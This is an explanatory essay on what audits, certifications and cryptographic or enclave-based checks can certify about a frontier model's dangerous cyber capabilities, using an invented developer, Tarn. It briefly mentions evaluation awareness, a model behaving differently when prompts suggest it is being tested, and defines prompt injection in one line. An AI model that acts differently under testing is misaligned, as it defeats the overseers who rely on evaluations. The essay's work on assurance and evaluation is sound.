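# What process assurance of an AI evaluation pipeline can and cannot certify about a model

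## From a test result to a claim of safety

In an AI evaluation, someone gives a model a set of tasks, scores its responses, and draws a conclusion about the model from the score. Companies that develop the most capable models run these tests before release, partly to find out whether a model would help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. Governments, customers and insurers then have to decide how far to rely on results that usually come from the company that wants to sell the model. An obvious remedy is to have an outsider check the results.

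An outsider might check whether the developer ran the evaluation faithfully, using the right model and the stated tests and reporting honestly what happened. This is process assurance, which means independent checking that people followed the prescribed steps. For example, an auditor might match a test log against the published figures. An outsider might instead ask whether the model is dangerous. Answering that requires substantive safety evidence, which bears directly on how likely a system is to cause harm in use. A researcher could gather such evidence by measuring how much further amateurs get into a realistic network with the model's help.

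As of December 2026, it has become a practical question whether a certificate of faithful testing should make anyone more confident that a model is safe, and by how much. Six American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Europe's standards bodies have also published EN 18286, a quality-management standard and the first standard to support the EU's AI Act, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced.

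### An evaluation, step by step

The evaluation pipeline is everything between a model and a reported result: the model version, the tasks, the prompts and tools, the grader, the aggregation of scores, the threshold and the report. Guidance on how to run one is recent. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft from the American standards agency NIST, divides the work into setting objectives and choosing tests, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, covers choosing and running tests in a similar order in its guide *Best Practice* (2026). The guide refers readers to the NIST draft for much of the detail and adds advice for outside evaluators. An invented developer, Tarn, and its model, Tarn-4, will illustrate these steps.

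To find out whether Tarn-4 would give serious help to a cyberattacker, Tarn's staff must first define "serious help". *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this by specifying an attacker, a method and a target. (A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.) Tarn borrows one of the paper's examples, in which a technically able person with no security training uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure.

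Nobody can run that experiment on a real power station, so Tarn chooses proxy tasks. It assembles 200 capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to break into a small practice system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. These are easy to grade because the solver either finds the string or doesn't. To set a threshold, Tarn pays a group of junior security staff to attempt the exercises without AI. They solve 40 per cent on average, and Tarn makes that its danger line. It reasons that a model scoring below the juniors could not help an amateur reach their level.

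The next step is elicitation, which means trying to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools or further training. Tarn's engineers give the model a command line and a debugger and try different instructions. They use 5 exercises for initial exploration and 150 for tuning, and hold back the remaining 45 until the end. The International Network recommends roughly these proportions so that engineers don't tune the settings to the exercises used for the final result.

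Tarn-4 then attempts each of the 45 exercises ten times while software logs every input and output. It succeeds in 126 of 450 attempts, or 28 per cent. Tarn publishes this figure beside its threshold of 40 per cent and releases the model to the public. A spokesperson tells reporters that Tarn-4 is safe.

Actual thresholds tend to be less precise. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes rules under which a model counts as "Critical" if it can, with no human help, find and build working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems. It also counts if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a statement of the goal. Neither condition is stated as a percentage, so somebody has to judge which scores would meet it. In August 2026, OpenAI drew on expert assessments as well as test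 results when it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for its Astra model.

### Six claims between the score and the verdict

The spokesperson's sentence does not follow from the number 28. Written out as an argument, it needs at least the following premises:

1. Identity: the model that took the test is the one Tarn named.
2. Execution: the test ran as Tarn specified it.
3. Reporting: the results Tarn published are complete and unaltered.
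4. Measurement: the test measures the danger it names.
5. Transfer: the result holds in deployment.
6. Acceptability: the risk that remains is tolerable.
7. Therefore, Tarn-4 is safe.

Any of the six can be false while all those above it are true, which is why it pays to keep them apart.

Confirming a model's identity is harder than it looks because the model reaches its testers through layers of software, which the International Network warns can degrade it. A provider may store the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory, limit it to shorter inputs, or misconfigure its message format. A degraded Tarn-4 would solve fewer exercises. In a test of ability, the lower score would disadvantage the developer, but in a test of danger it would fall on the side of the threshold that suggests the model is safe.

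Execution can fail in equally ordinary ways. Suppose sixty of the 450 attempts crashed because the practice system never started, and the grading script counted each crash as a failure by the model. The model then had only 390 real chances instead of the 450 Tarn specified. Reporting can fail even if every run worked properly. Tarn might have run the evaluation three times under slightly different settings, obtained 28, 36 and 44 per cent, and published only the 28. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that public information rarely reveals whether a company softened or withheld its negative findings.

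Tarn's logs yield two correct measures of Tarn-4's success. The model succeeded in 28 per cent of attempts, and it solved 24 of the 45 exercises (53 per cent) at least once in ten tries. An attacker who can retry freely will care about the second figure, but to use it, Tarn would have to let the junior staff retry as well and set a new threshold. Which comparison captures the danger depends on how attackers work, and that can't be determined from the logs. This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property its makers say it measures. Goemans and colleagues add a less innocent worry, that evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks on which the model happens to do badly.

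Two evaluations of GPT-6 Astra show how much the choice of test matters. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the outside evaluator Irregular found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws across a range of targets, but could not successfully attack fully hardened ones. In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, which reported that both models compromised a simulated company network that had been through a security design review and had no deliberately planted way in. Both reports could be accurate, because "hardened" covers many kinds of target and the two organisations tested different ones.

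The same British test illustrates transfer. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. But AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and it says the results do not reflect performance in public deployment. Applying the result to the public product requires a further finding about the safeguards. In OpenAI's own set of attempts to talk the model past its refusals, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, against 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is also a test score, and saying it would hold against attackers with months to spend is another transfer claim.

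Tarn-4 may be less safe in use than Tarn's test results suggest. Customers will connect it to tools its engineers never tried. Some attackers have private collections of software flaws and could use them to train the model further if they obtained its weights. A model may also behave differently when cues in a prompt suggest that it is being tested. Researchers call this possibility evaluation awareness, and the International Network treats it as a reason test results may not carry over to real use.

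Acceptability is another kind of claim, because it involves a value judgement. Goemans and colleagues call setting an acceptable level of risk a normative exercise that must also weigh a system's benefits, and they leave it to others. They also point out that cyberattack is one danger among several, and that risks which are each acceptable alone may be unacceptable together. So even if Tarn established all six claims, it could justify only a narrower statement than its spokesperson made, something like "Tarn-4 poses no unacceptable cyber risk". Calling the model "safe" without qualification would require a similar argument for every other serious danger, and then a judgement about the combined risk.

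### How far process assurance reaches

The natural hypothesis is that process assurance can certify identity, execution and reporting, while measurement, transfer and acceptability need substantive safety evidence. This is plausible because the first three claims are about past events on Tarn's computers, namely whether Tarn tested the right model, followed its protocol and published everything. Such events leave traces in logs, version numbers and the code itself, which an auditor can compare with the specification. The other three claims concern attackers, future uses and what the public should tolerate, which Tarn's records don't cover.

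ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this kind of work, makes a similar distinction. It defines verification as a confirmation of truthfulness, and a note applies the term to past events and results already obtained. It uses another term, validation, for claims about an intended future use, where the checker confirms only "plausibility".

Suppose each of the six claims has a 95 per cent chance of being true, given that those before it are true. The chance that all six are true is then about 74 per cent. An audit that removed every doubt about identity, execution and reporting would raise this to about 86 per cent, and no further audit of the same kind could raise it more. If the argument fails, Tarn has not shown that Tarn-4 is safe, but that does not mean the model is dangerous. The real probabilities are unknown and surely unequal. Goemans and colleagues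 treat each claim in their template as simply true or false and leave assigning probabilities to future work. A later paper, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), does this for the same cyber argument and considers how doubts about the parts should affect confidence in the whole.

Expert review complicates the hypothesis. Suppose Tarn asks three security experts whether capture-the-flag exercises are a fair stand-in for attacks on infrastructure, and they answer yes in a signed memorandum. An auditor can confirm that the memorandum exists, that the experts had no stake in Tarn, that they saw the exercises, and that they signed before the release. The auditor has then certified that qualified people reviewed the measurement, but not that they were right, and the certificate would read the same if they were wrong. A certified review of transfer would have the same limit.

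Arguments for the safety of AI systems include many such reviews. Goemans and colleagues call for outside validation of the choice of attack scenarios, expert opinion on the proxy tasks and independent review of the elicitation. They also list audits of a developer's internal quality management, including audits against the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001, as evidence that the developer tried hard enough to bring out a model's abilities, but they call this "more indirect evidence" than the documentation and transcripts of the test runs. Indirect evidence still has some value, because competent reviewers with proper access catch errors and a developer who expects them will probably take more care beforehand. How much value it has depends on how often reviews of this kind reach the right answer, which a record that the review took place doesn't show.

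The boundary is also unclear because some of the steps that protect measurement are themselves procedures. The International Network asks evaluators who use one AI model to grade another to compare a sample of the grades with human judgements. An auditor can confirm that Tarn did this and check the rate of agreement, and so learn about the quality of the measurement as well as Tarn's diligence.

### Who checks, and what they check

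People who certify products and organisations sort checks by who carries them out. ISO/IEC defines a first-party activity as one that the provider of the thing being assessed performs itself. Tarn's safety team is a first party, and so is an outside consultant who works on Tarn's behalf and under its control. A second party has an interest as a user. Examples are a bank that tests Tarn-4 before buying it, a consumer group, and a regulator that enforces product law to protect consumers. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest.

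Independence here means freedom from another's control or authority. ISO/IEC treats conflicts of interest separately, as a matter of impartiality, so a laboratory that relies on Tarn's fees for its income can be an independent third party and still have reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and call for urgent work on how to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

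Readers need to know what was checked as well as who checked it. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim is true, and "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. Verifying Tarn's claim means checking whether Tarn-4 scored 28 per cent on Tarn's test. Someone evaluating Tarn-4 might build a harder test and obtain 60 per cent without disputing Tarn's figure. Brundage and colleagues propose audits that include both activities, and they want auditors to be free to set their own measures instead of only confirming the ones a company has chosen.

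Irregular's and AISI's work shows that an outside evaluation can produce evidence about danger that no verification of a developer's figures would have found. But the list of six still applies, because the outside evaluator also has a model version, a protocol, a grader and a report. Anyone who relies on its score has to ask the same questions about it that they would have asked about Tarn's.

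## What a certificate says, and about what

Few of Tarn's customers will read its test logs. Most will ask for a certificate. Tarn could show them several kinds, each based on a different examination, so two companies can both advertise "independent certification" even though outsiders examined quite different things.

### The object and the requirements

The general name for this work is conformity assessment, which ISO/IEC defines as demonstrating that something fulfils specified requirements. The thing assessed, called the object, can be a product, process, management system, person, organisation or even a claim. A specified requirement is any stated need or expectation, and the definition doesn't require it to be demanding. A 2025 ISO/IEC draft guide to certification schemes allows requirements as exact as a measurement or as general as "safe to use", though it recommends outcomes with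 limiting values where possible.

The draft guide also sets out the steps. Suppose Tarn asks a certifier to assess its procedures for testing its models. The certifier begins with selection, which means planning the work and choosing a sample, say six of the forty evaluations Tarn ran last year. In the determination step, auditors interview staff and compare the logs of those six evaluations with Tarn's written procedures. Someone then reviews whether this evidence was suitable and sufficient, and decides whether Tarn has met the requirements. If it has, the certifier issues a statement saying so, called an attestation. (ISO/IEC reserves "certification" for attestation by a third party. If Tarn issued the statement itself, it would be a "declaration".) Surveillance follows, in which the certifier repeats some of the checks at intervals to keep the statement valid.

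The same certifier could apply the same steps to Tarn-4 itself. Selection would then mean choosing exercises, and determination would mean running the model on them. That certificate would be about Tarn-4, whereas the certifier of Tarn's procedures need never have run the model. ISO/IEC's draft guide keeps statements about procedures separate from statements about products, even when one scheme covers both. In its example, a certifier attests to a company's environmental management system, and the company itself declares that its product meets separate requirements on recycled material. Evidence about the management system does not establish that the product meets those requirements.

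A certificate usually covers more than the certifier examined. The draft guide notes that test results apply only to the items tested, while the final statement can cover the whole object. Tarn's certifier would infer from six evaluations that the procedures as a whole meet the requirements. Manufacturers have a similar problem because kettles from the same production line may differ, so stricter product schemes keep taking samples from the factory or from shops. Copies of an AI model are identical, so Tarn does not have to account for variation between copies. But Tarn can change the model, its instructions or its tools in an afternoon, and the certificate will be misleading unless the scheme specifies how much change requires a new assessment.

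### Certificates Tarn could hold

The table shows what Tarn could truthfully say after obtaining each main kind of certificate or report. The last, SOC 2, is an American accountants' report on a company's controls, such as its rules on who can access customer data.

| Form | Object | What Tarn could say |
|---|---|---|
| Management-system certification (certifier follows ISO/IEC 17021-1) | Tarn's procedures for developing and overseeing AI | "Our AI management system, within its stated scope, meets ISO/IEC 42001." |
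| Laboratory accreditation (ISO/IEC 17025) | A testing laboratory, for listed kinds of test | "Our laboratory is competent and impartial in running these tests." |
| Product certification (certifier follows ISO/IEC 17065) | A product, such as a stated version of Tarn-4 | "This version of Tarn-4 meets the scheme's requirements." |
| SOC 2, Type I | Controls over a described information system, on one date | "On 1 June, the design of our controls met the criteria." |
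| SOC 2, Type II | The same controls, over a period | "From January to June, our controls met the criteria in both design and operation." |

Some of these standards apply to the company and others to whoever checks it. Tarn would have to meet ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. Its certifier would have to meet ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers all management-system certifiers, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for certifying AI management systems. An accreditation body checks the certifier. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report by Europe's standards bodies, describes these layers and names ISO/IEC 17065 as the preferred standard when third parties assess high-risk AI systems under European law.

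Only product certification certifies the model itself, and even that may reveal little about how dangerous the model is. For example, a scheme could require only that Tarn-4 tell users they are talking to a machine, and the model could meet that requirement and still help someone attack a power station.

Laboratory accreditation is relevant to measurement because it attests to a laboratory's competence, and ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to validate methods they devise themselves. An accredited laboratory that invented a new cyber test would therefore have to show that the test suited its purpose. A chemistry laboratory can do this with a sample of known composition, but nobody has a model of known dangerousness, so an AI laboratory would have to rely on weaker comparisons, such as one with Tarn's junior security staff.

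The most likely misuse of a management-system certificate is to present it as a finding about a product, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids companies to use a certifier's mark in this way. In the forum thread *CB Registration Marks*, Vianna quotes an earlier edition, which says the mark may not appear on a product, on packaging that consumers see, or "in any other way that may be interpreted as denoting product conformity". The same passage bars certifiers from letting clients put the mark on laboratory test reports. Tarn could therefore print its ISO/IEC 42001 mark on its letterhead, but not on a laboratory's report that Tarn-4 scored 28 per cent. Certifiers can enforce such rules through their contracts with clients, but they have no similar way to stop customers who see the letterhead from wrongly concluding on their own that the certificate is about the product.

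### ISO/IEC 42001 in practice

Snode Technologies, a South African company that sells AI-based cyber defence, obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in July 2026. Its announcement, ITWeb's *Snode achieves ISO/IEC 42001 certification for responsible AI governance* (2026), correctly describes the certificate as covering Snode's AI management system, which an outside body, SanCert, assessed. A customer can conclude that Snode has procedures for managing AI and that SanCert found they met the standard. But SanCert could have certified the management system without checking how many attacks Snode's software misses, how often it raises false alarms, or whether an attacker could fool it.

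A certificate's scope limits its claim further, because it specifies which parts of the company the certifier assessed. Aventra Group, a Malaysian technology provider, describes its ISO/IEC 42001 certification as covering its operations, technology infrastructure and core business applications, but gives no model version, error rate or test result. Two very different models could therefore fall within the same scope without any change to its wording. Yet the company's release, LiveNews.co.nz's *Among the Giants* (2026), promises that clients can "entirely bypass" reviews of a new supplier that would otherwise take months. It is reasonable to skip checking whether the supplier has an AI policy and someone in charge of it. But a client who also skipped checking whether the software works would be relying on the certifier to have tested it, which may not have happened.

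Reports of a clean audit need the same care. *Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance* (iomtoday.co.im, 2026) reports that Dynascale, a technology group on the Isle of Man, gained its certificate with no non-conformances, or departures from the standard. The standard covers matters such as transparency, bias management, human oversight and risk. The result reflects well on Dynascale's procedures but doesn't measure how many faults its software has. Companies also set many of their own risk criteria under management-system standards. Auditors would check that Tarn had a danger line, had reasons for it and acted on it. They could find all this in order whether the line was 40 or 60 per cent.

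The timing of audits is a further limit. Schellman's *ISO Certification Services Processes* describes one certification firm's schedule. The first surveillance audit begins within twelve months of the certification decision and the second takes place the following year, and clients must disclose significant changes in their organisation. This schedule suits procedures, which change slowly, but Tarn might release three models between visits without changing its procedures, and its certificate would remain valid.

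Experience with medical devices still provides a serious argument for certifying procedures. According to the European technical report distributed by iTeh Standards, certifiers used to insist on assessing the maker's whole quality system if a device contained software. They reasoned that nobody can test software exhaustively, so checks on the finished device give too little assurance. The report concludes that the only way to ensure such a device is safe is to assess whether its maker uses state-of-the-art processes to develop it and monitor it after sale. European law no longer requires this route for every software device, but according to the report, no manufacturer is known to have chosen another.

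The argument applies even more strongly to a language model, which accepts any text. Tarn's 45 exercises cover a tiny fraction of what attackers might ask of Tarn-4, and good engineering practice may reduce failures that no test would have found. But calling process assessment "the only way" to ensure safety is an overstatement, because it can ensure safety only if people already know which processes produce safe products, and they learn that by examining the products. Makers of medical software have had decades to do so. The guidance on testing advanced AI models is mostly a year or two old, so calling a process "state of the art" is a weaker reason to trust it there.

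### Auditing controls and auditing accounts

Licensed accountants use the SOC 2 criteria to assess controls over an organisation's information systems (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) also has criteria for how a company describes the system being assessed, which it proposed to update in November 2026 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). The description matters because the accountant's opinion covers only the system described. If Tarn described only its customer database, even a report that found no problems would not be evidence about how Tarn tests models.

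Accountants also distinguish two levels of assurance. To give reasonable assurance, an auditor does enough work to make a wrong conclusion unlikely and states the conclusion positively: "In our opinion, the controls met the criteria." To give limited assurance, an auditor does less work and states a more guarded conclusion, such as "Nothing came to our attention to suggest that the controls did not meet the criteria." A SOC 2 report gives reasonable assurance.

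"Reasonable assurance" and "limited assurance" describe how confident the auditor is in a conclusion, whatever that conclusion is about. Reasonable assurance that Tarn followed its test procedures does not provide even limited assurance that Tarn-4 is safe.

Financial auditing has the same division. A company's financial controls include rules such as requiring two people to approve a large payment, while its accounts include figures such as the amount of cash in the bank. An auditor can find the controls weak and still conclude that the accounts are right, after checking the figures directly and having the company correct any errors. The accounts can also be wrong despite good controls, because two managers can collude to get around the two-person rule. Good controls let an auditor do less direct checking, but auditing standards still require some for every material item.

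Process assurance resembles an audit of a company's financial controls, and substantive safety evidence resembles direct checks on the figures in its accounts. PwC UK (2025) drew a similar distinction when it launched a service offering formal assurance over AI controls, which it described as separate from its existing work of testing and validating AI tools. If AI auditors followed the rule used in financial audits, strong evaluation procedures would justify fewer independent tests of a model, but some would always be required.

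The analogy fails when an auditor turns from the controls to the model itself. Accounting standards specify when a sale counts as revenue and how to value unsold stock, so two competent auditors with the same documents should arrive at similar figures. No comparable rule specifies what score on which exercises amounts to "serious help" for a cyberattacker. *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards*, published in 2021 by the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, named the lack of commonly accepted standards as a main barrier to checking AI systems for compliance. *The trust problem with AI*, published later by the Canadian accounting body CPABC, still describes clear and consistent criteria for auditing AI as "emerging".

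The difference is one of degree, because accountants also make judgements, such as how many of a bank's borrowers will default. But they agree on what they are estimating, and they can later compare the estimate with the actual defaults. Two evaluators of Tarn-4 may disagree about what to estimate. An auditor can still give reasonable assurance that Tarn reported its 28 per cent correctly, because Tarn's own protocol sets out how to calculate it.

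### Adding tests of the product

In October 2026, the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched a joint offering that combines the two kinds of evidence. The partners call it the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It pairs a SOC 2 examination, which covers the company's controls, with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, meaning systems that take actions such as sending emails or changing records. Under AIUC-1, AIUC also tests the agent itself and repeats the tests every quarter.

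According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, AIUC-1 has more than fifty controls, which address dangers such as prompt injection, in which hostile text in a web page or email overrides an agent's instructions. An outside audit firm reviews the controls once a year, and the agent is tested every quarter. The quarterly tests improve on a management-system certificate because an agent can fail them even if its maker's paperwork is perfect. They also partly address the problem that agents change after certification, since the June tests might reveal a flaw introduced by a March update.

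Most of the weak points Zeltser identifies concern what the certificate covers. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the seller decides which agent to submit, with which tools and data. A buyer could easily end up using a different configuration. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results as well. Documents alone can satisfy some of AIUC-1's requirements on safety and effects on society. A company might get a certificate for a customer-service agent built on Tarn-4 even if no one has measured how much Tarn-4 helps a cyberattacker.

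Several certificates may also provide less assurance than they seem to. Sensiba, a firm that offers AIUC-1 audits, says companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate have a head start because they can reuse overlapping controls, particularly in governance and data security. That saves money, but the second certificate partly repeats the first for those controls.

AIUC has a conflict of interest because it writes the requirements, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser compares this to the credit-rating agencies, whose fees came from the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that lenient certification would cost them money, because they would have to pay when a certified agent caused losses. This argument is somewhat persuasive for harms that lead to insurance claims,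 but much less so for harm to strangers who never discover that an agent was responsible, or for a disaster larger than any policy would cover.

Some of the marketing already claims more than the examinations show. BSI, a British certification body, audits the governance, policies and operational controls for AIUC-1. Its sales page, BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, says certification helps companies show that their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment". The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body that keeps a public register of suppliers' security credentials, announced that an AIUC-1 label in the register would identify suppliers that have "demonstrated safe, secure, and reliable AI agents". It would be easier to defend the narrower claim that the named agent withstood a stated set of attacks on a stated date and that an auditor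 found its maker had the required controls.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers might mistake findings of limited scope for a broader endorsement of a system. Her firm audits companies for AIUC-1 and has a commercial interest in such audits, but she still recommends that buyers find out which safeguards an assessor left out as well as which it examined.

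## Proving that a test ran as reported

To confirm Tarn's 28 per cent, an auditor must establish the first three claims: identity, execution and reporting. If Tarn opens its files and computers to the auditor, the auditor can check most of this from ordinary records. Developers often refuse that access because the model is their most valuable property. The auditor, in turn, may want to keep the test questions from the developer. Specialised hardware and cryptographic proofs can help check a result when the two sides don't trust each other.

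### Hashes, logs and repeated runs

The easiest way to identify the exact version of a model is with a hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash, and if Tarn altered even one of Tarn-4's weights (the billions of numbers that make up the model), the hash would change. Tarn can publish the hash before the test. The auditor can then recompute it from the file used in the test and from the file that Tarn runs for its customers.

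A hash detects any change to a file, but it is a poor guide to whether the model behaves differently. If Tarn stores the weights at lower precision, their hash changes even if the model answers almost exactly as before. If Tarn instead keeps the weights and rewrites the hidden instructions that precede every customer's message, the weights' hash stays the same, though the model may behave quite differently. An auditor therefore needs hashes of everything that can affect the score, including the instructions, tools, exercises, settings and grading script.

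The log of each attempt is the main evidence that a test ran as reported. An auditor can regrade the saved transcripts and check whether the count is still 126 successes. Reading them would also reveal the sixty crashed attempts in the earlier example, which Tarn's script had counted as failures. If Tarn gives an outsider a hash of the log on the day of the test, any later edit to the log can be detected. But Tarn could have falsified the log before hashing it, so the auditor should also repeat some of the attempts.

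Suppose 45 of the 450 records are false, and the auditor can recognise a false record by repeating the attempt. Repeating 30 randomly chosen attempts would catch at least one false record about 96 per cent of the time. With only five false records, the chance falls to about 29 per cent. Sampling is therefore likely to catch widespread fabrication but will often miss a few altered attempts. Five attempts change Tarn's score by only about one percentage point, which matters only if the score is close to the danger line.

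Recognising a false record is harder than this example assumes, because models choose their words partly at random. Removing that randomness doesn't fully solve the problem. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that the rounding errors in a model's arithmetic depend on details such as how many requests the computer processes together. A tiny difference can change one word, and every later word may then change too. Some developers have made their software repeatable, so that the same input always gives the same output. Without such software, the auditor has to compare success rates instead of individual replies. If Tarn and the auditor each made 450 independent attempts, their results would typically differ by about three percentage points by chance. The auditor would therefore have reason to doubt Tarn's 28 per cent after getting 44 per cent, but not after getting 31 per cent.

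An auditor who holds a copy of the weights can also use the method in *TopLoc* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025). The provider saves a compact fingerprint of the model's intermediate calculations, and the auditor checks whether the claimed model would have produced it, allowing for small rounding differences. In the paper's experiments, the method caught every unauthorised change to the model, prompt or precision, with no false alarms.

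Tarn can also register the test in advance by giving an outsider the model's hash, the exercises, the number of attempts, the danger threshold and a rule for handling crashes. Tarn then couldn't quietly raise the threshold from 40 to 45 per cent because the model had scored 42. Registration takes little effort and needs no special technology, but it constrains Tarn only where the protocol is specific. If Tarn registered "appropriate prompting" without specifying the prompts, it could still try several and pick among them.

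### Running the test in a sealed computer

All these checks become harder if Tarn won't hand over its weights. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, offers a way around this. It is a part of a computer that has its memory encrypted by the processor and shielded even from the people who own and operate the machine. The processor can also produce an attestation, which in computing means a signed record of which code and data ran.

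Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, describes how to check such a record remotely. The verifier confirms that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, that the hash of the loaded software matches a version they trust, and that the record contains a fresh random number they supplied, so nobody can pass off an old record as new. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests that regulators could use enclaves to verify that a developer ran a specific safety evaluation and got a specific result.

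Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a working prototype. Applied to Tarn, their protocol would go as follows:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and the dataset.
2. An enclave starts from a publicly available software image, creates a fresh encryption key, and publishes a signed record of both.
3. Tarn checks the record, encrypts its model with the key and sends it in. The auditor does the same with the test code and dataset.
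4. Inside the enclave, software decrypts and hashes all three, then runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area from which neither the model nor the test code can interfere with the rest.
5. The enclave signs a record that binds the hashes of the model, code and dataset to a single overall score, and publishes it in a public log.
6. Later, a customer connects to another enclave. Software there retrieves the audit record, hashes the model that Tarn has loaded, and stops if the hashes differ.
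7. The customer sends an encrypted prompt and receives a reply, along with a signed record that links the prompt, the reply, the model and the audit score.

The last two steps show that the model answering a particular customer is the one that was audited, which most audits don't establish. If Tarn-4 gave that customer a dangerous answer, the customer could show a regulator that the audited model had produced it.

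The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, in Amazon's enclaves, which had ordinary processors (CPUs) but no graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run language models. To save memory, the team quantised the model, storing each weight in four bits. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering exam questions, summarisation and toxic language. It answered 51.4 per cent of the exam questions correctly in the enclave, against 58.9 per cent for a sixteen-bit version on a GPU. Part of the gap came from replies that the grading script couldn't parse. Without them, the enclave's score was 57.4 per cent. The model produced toxic text in 2.4 per cent of cases in the enclave and 2.6 per cent on the GPU.

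At the prices Schnabl and colleagues give, processing 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary CPU with the same number of cores, and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave therefore cost about twice as much as the ordinary CPU and about 48 times as much as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report the second ratio as 21.7, but that figure compares the ordinary CPU with the GPU. The enclave was also about a hundred times slower than the GPU, at 1.84 tokens a second against 202.

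Newer hardware has removed most of that penalty. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that protecting the connection between a CPU and a GPU adds less than 7 per cent overhead when running an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, and almost none for one with 70 billion. The largest models need several GPUs at once, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* described as a central limitation in April 2026. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) had described a system that also encrypts the links between GPUs and lets a remote user verify the whole setup. Overhead is therefore no longer a good reason to dismiss enclaves for audits of large models.

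Everyone who relies on the signed record must still trust the hardware maker. For the prototype, that was Amazon, which also operated the cloud. Researchers have broken enclaves several times, for example by giving a processor false information about where its memory is. The record identifies the software in use, so people can reject versions with known flaws, but undiscovered flaws remain a risk. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on enclaves from different makers, so that a forger would have to defeat all of them to fake the result. However, this puts Tarn's weights at greater risk, because a thief could steal them by breaking into any one of the enclaves.

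Under the protocol, Tarn may have the enclave make a smaller, quantised copy of Tarn-4, test the copy, and deploy the original. A signed record shows that the copy came from the original, but not that the two are equally capable. Suppose the copy solved 35 per cent of Tarn's exercises and the original would have solved 42. The audit record would be accurate, but Tarn would have wrongly placed the model below its danger line. An auditor could check for such a difference by running at least a sample of the exercises on both versions.

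An enclave also runs whatever test code the auditor and regulator agreed on, with any mistakes it contains. If the grading script counted crashes as failures, the signed record would certify the resulting score. Bicakci makes the same point about AI systems that score grant applications. An attestation can show that the approved model applied the approved scoring rules to an unaltered application, but not that the score was fair.

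### Proving a computation without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "verifiable testing" for proofs that a reported score came from a stated model and dataset under a stated protocol. These proofs rest on mathematical assumptions, so they don't require trust in a chip maker.

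South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, demonstrated the approach from start to finish. (A zkSNARK is a kind of zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check.) The developer first translates the model into a list of arithmetic operations and publishes a hash of its weights, which commits the developer to those weights. It then runs the test normally, saving every input and output. Afterwards, it generates a proof for each input-output pair, showing that weights with the published hash produce that output from that input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

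The developer then has to combine hundreds or thousands of these proofs into a claim about a score. It could publish them all with their outputs, so that readers could calculate the score themselves. Or it could keep the outputs private and generate a further proof that the individual proofs are valid and give a score of, say, 28 per cent. Keeping the outputs private protects against competitors training a copycat model on them, but it also hides things the developer didn't set out to measure. South and colleagues give the example of a facial recognition system whose overall accuracy conceals much better results for white and male faces. An outsider could discover this from the outputs, so a more private proof leaves less evidence about safety.

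A proof of a test score shows only that some model with hash H achieved it. To connect the score to a product, a customer can challenge the developer to prove that a particular reply came from weights with the same hash. The developer can generate this proof afterwards, so the customer doesn't have to wait for it before reading the reply. Each challenge covers a single reply, but random challenges discourage cheating. If a developer secretly answered one request in twenty with a cheaper model, sixty random challenges would catch it about 95 per cent of the time.

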